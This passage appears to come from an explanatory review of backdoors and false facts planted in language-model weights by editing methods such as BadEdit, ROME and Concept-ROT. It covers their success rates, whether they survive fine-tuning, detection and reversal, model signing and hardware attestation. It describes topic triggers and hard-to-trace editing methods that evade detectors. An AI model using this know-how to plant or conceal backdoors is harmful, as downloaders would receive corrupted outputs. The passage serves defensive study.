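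The paper considers two kinds of defence, fine-tuning the model and searching the training data for poisoned examples. The second cannot work here because the attacker publishes a finished model and no data. The paper does not test whether someone could find the edit by inspecting the weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were fairly simple, and that the method might work less well with long documents or with subtler triggers, such as a whole sentence or a grammatical pattern.

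### Tests by other researchers

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran BadEdit with its original settings on several models for *BackdoorLLM*, their benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the attacker's label when the prompt contained no solved examples.

| Model | SST-2, no trigger | SST-2, trigger | AGNews, no trigger | AGNews, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
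| GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) | 58.9 | 99.5 | 27.5 | 98.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 51.0 | 88.6 | 34.1 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.1 | 60.7 | 31.7 | 57.0 |

About half the reviews in SST-2 really are negative, so the success rates need to be compared with the columns without the trigger. The 60.7% success rate on Llama-3 is only about 13 points above the rate without the trigger. These figures are therefore not directly comparable with those in the BadEdit paper, where the unedited models scored close to zero. On a third task, which asked for text with a negative slant, the trigger had no useful effect on Llama-2, as 40.5% of outputs were negative with it and 45.5% without it.

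Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models resist BadEdit better, perhaps because their extra weights make it harder to find the right pairs to change. But size cannot fully explain the results, because the original paper reported success rates of 96% or more on Llama-2-13B, which is larger than either Llama model in the table, though it had no chat training. The benchmark also kept the original choice of layers, which may not suit other models. The newer models were not hard to backdoor in general, since five fine-tuning attacks all reached at least 95% on SST-2 with the same Llama-3 model.

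Results on small recent models also count against size as the explanation. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied BadEdit to three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, and success on SST-2 was only 49% to 69%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, likewise found BadEdit's effectiveness on the latest open models "significantly limited". It is not clear why these models are harder to edit. Models trained to refuse harmful requests seem to pose a further difficulty. *DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that backdoors planted by editing are often unstable in such models, although its method made the backdoors more reliable.

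### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

Cui and colleagues also fine-tuned their backdoored models, first on clean SST-2 data and then on programming and mathematics. BadEdit's success rate was 48% to 54% after the first round and 51% to 55% after the second. By their measure, which divides success after training by success before it, the backdoor persisted almost perfectly in two of the three models. But SST-2 has only two labels, so a rate near 50% may be close to what the model would produce without a backdoor, which would leave little for the fine-tuning to remove.

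Better evidence comes from work on edited facts. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, compared 254 combinations of model, editing method and training method, and found that edits generally weaken. How much they weaken depends heavily on the model. With 100 facts written by MEMIT, full fine-tuning on reasoning questions changed the success rate as follows:

- GPT-J: from 99.1% to 98.0%
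- GPT2-XL: from 80.0% to 81.2%
- Llama-2-7B: from 86.0% to 22.7%

Li and colleagues tested BadEdit's survival on the first two models, also with full fine-tuning, and reported no such test on Llama-2. A trigger may behave differently from a fact, but their claim of robustness rests on the two models where MEMIT's edits last best. The training method also matters. Under LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone, the success rate fell to 58.4% on GPT2-XL but was 76.3% on Llama-2.

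A user who wants to remove an unknown edit might try training only some of the layers. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 with another editing method, AlphaEdit. Training all layers left 98% of 100 false facts in place, training only the edited layers left 66%, and training only the unedited layers left 72%. The last result seems to conflict with Wen and Zhang's finding, in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), that keeping the edited layers fixed helps edits survive. Cheng and colleagues suggest that when fewer layers can change, each changes more, which disrupts the edit even if the edited layers stay fixed. Both studies found that edits are fragile, and Wen and Zhang found that models lose edited facts much more easily than facts from their original training.

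Defences designed to remove backdoors do better than ordinary fine-tuning. *Lethe* (2025) describes one that dilutes the backdoor's influence in both the weights and the prompt. It cut the average success rate of backdoors made with BadEdit, ROME and MEMIT to 2.03%, compared with 9.09% for an earlier defence. The 2026 survey had more mixed results. Some defences substantially lowered accuracy on clean inputs, and one type may have made the edit more effective in certain settings.

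### Topics as triggers

BadEdit needs a fixed word or phrase as its trigger. Grimes and colleagues removed this limit with Concept-ROT, which makes a whole topic act as the trigger. They treat a key as a sum of parts, each standing for something the text is about. Because W is a matrix, its output for the key is the sum of its outputs for those parts. If prompts about chemistry share a part that other prompts lack, a single ROME-style edit to W's output for that part affects prompts about chemistry and leaves most others alone. They estimate the shared part from the keys of sample prompts on the topic.

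They tested eight topics, including ancient civilisations and computer science, and chose a harmless target behaviour in which the edited model replies "No." to any question on the topic. With sample prompts from other topics for contrast, the average success rates were 89.7% on Gemma-7B, 88.7% on Llama-3.1-8B and 91.1% on Mistral-7B. General benchmark scores fell by at most three points. These models are newer than GPT-J, so BadEdit's poor results on recent models are probably due more to its method than to any general resistance to editing.

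Most of the failures occurred with prompts that were only loosely related to the topic, or with prompts on other subjects that resembled it. An attacker can narrow the trigger so that only prompts very typical of the topic set it off, but it will then miss more of the other prompts on that topic. A topic trigger needs no strange word that a filter could catch. However, ordinary users ask about chemistry far more often than they type a meaningless string of letters, so they are much more likely to set off the backdoor by accident and notice that something is wrong.

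## Detecting an edit and checking where weights came from

A downloader can look for an edit by questioning the model or analysing its weights. They can look more effectively if they also have a trusted copy of the original to compare it with.

### Asking the model questions

Suppose an attacker has changed one fact out of a million, and every fact is equally likely to be the target. A tester who asks about 1,000 of them at random has a 0.1% chance of hitting the changed one, and would need 500,000 questions for an even chance. The tester must also read the individual answers, because one error on a 1,000-question benchmark lowers the score by only 0.1 percentage points, which looks like noise.

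A tester can improve the odds by asking about facts that an attacker is likely to target, since a lie about vaccines does more harm than one about a minor footballer. If there is a 50% chance that the target is among 10,000 facts that matter, 1,000 questions drawn from those will find it 5% of the time. A school could also keep a fixed list of questions covering its syllabus, put them to every new model and compare the answers with the textbook. This takes little work, but the list has to stay private so that an attacker cannot choose a fact that isn't on it.

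A backdoor is harder to find because the tester also needs the trigger. A tester could try each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, but a trigger of two tokens could be any of about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred models with backdoors and tried to recover the triggers. They assumed the defender knows what the backdoor makes the model do, such as comply with harmful requests. They think the task is hopeless without that knowledge, because countless harmless phrases, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish, also change a model's behaviour.

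Even with that advantage, they had limited success. Trying thousands of single tokens often turned up the planted trigger, but many other tokens also made the models comply. Two methods that search for a prompt step by step never recovered the trigger, and the best method recovered it 42% of the time. Detecting that something was wrong with the models was easier, because their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10 points. However, Hughes and colleagues made their backdoors by fine-tuning. BadEdit barely changed GPT-J's scores on ordinary tasks, so testers may find fewer clues.

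### Comparing the weights with a trusted original

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and functions such as SHA-256 are designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A downloader who compared PoisonGPT's hashes with those of EleutherAI's files would have seen that they differed. The trusted hash has to come from somewhere the attacker does not control, because a hash on the lookalike page would match the lookalike file. A mismatch can also be innocent, for example if someone saved the same weights at lower precision.

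Subtracting the original weights from the suspect ones shows which weights changed. After a ROME edit, only one matrix differs, and apart from rounding, the difference has rank one. Each of BadEdit's 15 examples contributes at most two keys, so according to its formula the difference in each of the three edited layers has rank at most 30. An arbitrary change to a matrix the size of GPT-J's W could have rank as high as 4,096. Fine-tuning the whole model normally alters nearly every matrix, so a change confined to so few matrices would strongly suggest editing.

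The difference may help identify the planted fact. ROME's row vector is (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where k* is the key of the edited subject. In principle, a checker could run many names through the model and look for those whose keys have the largest dot product with that vector.

These checks fail when the publisher openly offers a new model. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes GPT-J on history lessons, plants the falsehood about Gagarin and uploads the result as a history tutor. The hashes and most of the weights should differ from EleutherAI's even without the edit. Subtracting EleutherAI's weights gives the combined change from the fine-tuning and the edit, and only the attacker has the fine-tuned version without the edit. If the attacker used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, the legitimate change is itself a sum of relatively few rank-one matrices, so a low-rank difference is no longer suspicious.

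### Examining the suspect weights alone

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, looked for ways to analyse an edited matrix without the original. They use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The u's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. The numbers σ, called singular values, give the sizes of the components in descending order. ROME promotes the planted answer so strongly that its update tends to appear among the largest components.

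The earlier ROME example with two numbers per vector shows this. The original W was the identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1. The edited matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 3), has singular values of about 3.18 and 0.94. Its v₁ is about (0.35, 0.94), which points in nearly the same direction as the update's row vector, (1, 2).

In real models, how closely the largest component matches the update varies. Youssef and colleagues measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity was 0.98 in GPT2-XL and 0.77 in GPT-J, but only 0.20 in Llama-3, where the edit is spread over several of the top components.

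One method for reversing an edit deletes up to 15 of the largest components. It requires no training and no knowledge of the edited fact. The original answer counts as restored if the model's next token is the same as before the edit.

They also built a tool, EditScope, that identifies the planted object, such as "Gagarin". It gives the model a fixed, meaningless input with the edited matrix in place and trains other weights in the model until the output is the planted object. They trained it on 600 edits whose objects they knew, then tested it on new ones. The table gives their results for ROME, in percent.

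| Model | Planted object identified | Original answer restored | Planted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 62.9 | 26.1 |

For each model, the last two columns use the number of deleted components that restored the most answers. A defender would not know that number, but deleting 15 components from every model lowers the restoration rate by at most 1.3 points.

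Deletion removes the planted answer more reliably than it restores the original one. In the two-number example, deleting the largest component changes the output for the edited key from (2, 5) to about (1.4, −0.2), rather than the original (2, 1), because that component also contained part of the original matrix. A real W has thousands of components, so deletion removes a proportionately smaller part of it. On six general language tests, the edited Llama-3 did about as well after deletion as before.

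EditScope's results depend on 600 practice edits that started from the unedited model, which a defender in this position does not have. The defender would have to make practice edits to the suspect model instead, and the paper does not test that. EditScope also outputs an object for any matrix it receives, so its output does not show that anyone edited the model.

For that purpose, Youssef and colleagues propose watching how the model continues 100 unrelated passages as more and more components are deleted. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage with edited weights, compared with 1.37 with unedited weights. The difference was smaller in Llama-3, where the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. The researchers don't report how often a yes-or-no test based on these counts would be wrong. ROME edits are easier to spot in the two GPT models because they push most rows of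 W in the same direction. In GPT-J, this made the rows over 25 times more similar on average in some cases. PoisonGPT is a ROME edit of GPT-J, so measuring row similarity would probably expose it. The measurement does not work on Llama-3, where the update pushes about half the rows in one direction and the rest in the opposite direction.

An attacker can also choose an editing method that is harder to trace. With MEMIT, deletion restored at most 55% of original answers on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that do not affect the knowledge to be preserved, and EditScope identified fewer than 3% of the objects planted with AlphaEdit. Deletion still reversed 64% of these edits on Llama-3, but only after 2,162 components were removed.

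Youssef and colleagues cite BadEdit as a threat but do not test their methods on it, and nobody else appears to have done so. BadEdit uses MEMIT's formula over three layers, which suggests that it would be harder to reverse than ROME. But all its examples push the model towards the same word, such as "Negative", and those changes might add up to one large component. A defender could delete components without knowing the trigger, but would need the trigger to check that the backdoor was gone.

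### Classifiers and the dispute over reversal

Earlier detectors start from a suspect fact instead of a suspect matrix. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a classifier that takes a prompt about a fact and decides whether the model's answer comes from its original training or from an edit. It uses the model's last hidden state and next-token probabilities. ROME edits are relatively easy to detect because edited models assign unusually high probability to planted answers. A defender can train the classifier on another version of the same base model without knowing any of the edits in the suspect one.

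These methods need a list of facts to check, so the problem of finding one fact in a million remains. The classifier is more useful once someone has noticed a strange answer. It could help a teacher who has seen the reply about Gagarin find out whether somebody planted the error or the model learned it in training.

Mao and colleagues trained a similar classifier and found that it detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy but generalised poorly to editing methods it was not trained on. They also conclude that edits to the weights are "difficult to revert without access to original model states". Their main text supports this only with reasoning, because the reversal experiment it reports tested false facts placed in the prompt. The results of Youssef and colleagues contradict the claim for ROME on the GPT models. The claim is more accurate for AlphaEdit and for Qwen2.5, where a quarter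 of planted answers survived reversal.

Finding an edit does not prove bad intent. Red Hat began the *LLM Forensics* project with Brno University of Technology in 2025 to find the traces that ROME leaves in weights. The project lists telling malicious edits from legitimate updates as a central difficulty. Some publishers may edit their own models to prove ownership. In *PREE*, Yue, Xu and colleagues (2025) taught models to give the invented name "Virendale" as the answer to 100 questions about places whenever a particular made-up passage came first. The owner can later test a suspected copy by asking it these questions after the passage.

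Llama-3 produced the mark 92% of the time and Qwen2.5 98%. After LoRA fine-tuning on 52,000 examples, these rates fell to 57% and 97%. Such a mark is technically a backdoor with a harmless output, so a perfect backdoor detector would flag it too.

### Checking who published the weights

Instead of searching for an edit, a downloader can also check where the weights came from. This means asking whether the file is the one the named publisher released and, separately, how the publisher produced it.

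Hugging Face's protected account names partly answer the first, but they did not help a user who went to EleuterAI's page. A digital signature can follow the model wherever it goes. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which works on the security of freely shared software. Signing and checking a model involve five steps:

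1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has, and releases the signature with the model.
3. The downloader computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.
4. The downloader uses the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact list.
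5. The downloader checks that the signer is the publisher they had in mind.

Publishers who do not want to keep a signing key secret can use Sigstore, a signing service that ties the signature to an existing online account. It also records signing events in a log that anyone can check, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

The outcome in the PoisonGPT case would have depended on the fifth step, because Mithril could have validly signed its copy under the lookalike name. The check would have stopped PoisonGPT only if EleutherAI had signed the real GPT-J and the school's software had required EleutherAI's signature.

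Some large companies now sign models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's hub, Kaggle, has also integrated the signing standard. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the software and noted that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face then gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what its makers intended.

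Signatures would also help against later kinds of impersonation. The repository that posed as an OpenAI release in May 2026 belonged to an account called Open-OSS, while The Hacker News (2026) gives the real address as openai/privacy-filter. A filter for misspelled names might well have let "Open-OSS" through, since it is not a misspelling of "openai", but a program that required OpenAI's signature would have rejected it. According to Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI*, the harmful code was in files that accompanied the weights, and six other repositories used almost identical code. A check of the weights alone would have missed it, whereas the OpenSSF standard can cover every file in the folder. Signatures should also help with the namespace reuse that Unit 42 described, in which an attacker registers an account name that its owner has given up, because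 the attacker would not have the previous owner's key.

None of this would stop a BadEdit model from an unknown publisher who uses an honest name. The account is genuine, the file is the one the publisher meant to release, and the publisher can sign it.

### Checking how the weights were produced

The obvious way to check a publisher's account of its training is to repeat the training. Huynh and Hardouin point out that this does not work even when the publisher releases all the code and data. Randomness in the hardware and software means that a second run produces different weights, and a large model costs too much to train twice. Mithril's answer was AICert, the tool it had advertised in the PoisonGPT post. AICert relies on hardware attestation, in which a security component of the computer vouches for what the machine ran. The component is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), or a virtual version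 of one supplied by a cloud company. The documentation in Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) sets out roughly this process:

1. As a rented machine starts up, the TPM records hashes of its basic software, including the operating system.
2. The customer's computer requests a signed report of these hashes and breaks the connection if they differ from the expected values.
3. The machine fetches exact, fixed versions of the base model and the training data, then fine-tunes the model in a sealed environment with no outside connection.
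4. The TPM signs a certificate that links the hash of the finished weights to the hashes of the code and data.
5. A downloader verifies the certificate and checks that it matches the weights they received.

An edit made after the fourth step changes the hash of the weights, so the certificate no longer matches. At present, a publisher can leave out the certificate without arousing suspicion. If downloaders insisted on certificates, the publisher of a BadEdit model would have to plant the backdoor during the recorded process, where others could look for it in the code or data. Insisting on certificates would have ruled out PoisonGPT, but also the genuine GPT-J, because EleutherAI released it two years before Mithril began work on AICert.

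A certificate does not show that the publisher is honest. Mithril warns that AICert does not inspect the code or data for threats, and that users must also examine AICert itself. If somebody fine-tuned PoisonGPT with AICert, the certificate would correctly name PoisonGPT as the base model, but the new model might still credit Gagarin with the moon landing.

Mithril did release the tool, which Millet announced in *AICert v1.0* about a year after PoisonGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, supported the work. Millet described the tool as a proof of concept that covered fine-tuning but not training a model from scratch. It seems to have developed little since then. As of May 2025, the public code had not changed since June 2024, and the documentation still included a warning against using it in production. H Company, a French AI start-up,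 has since bought Mithril. H Company's co-founder Charles Kantor told Sifted that the reasons were security and talent.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a training platform that hashes the data, base model, settings and finished weights as training runs, then signs the record. Downloaders therefore have to trust whoever runs the platform, rather than the publisher, to report these details honestly.
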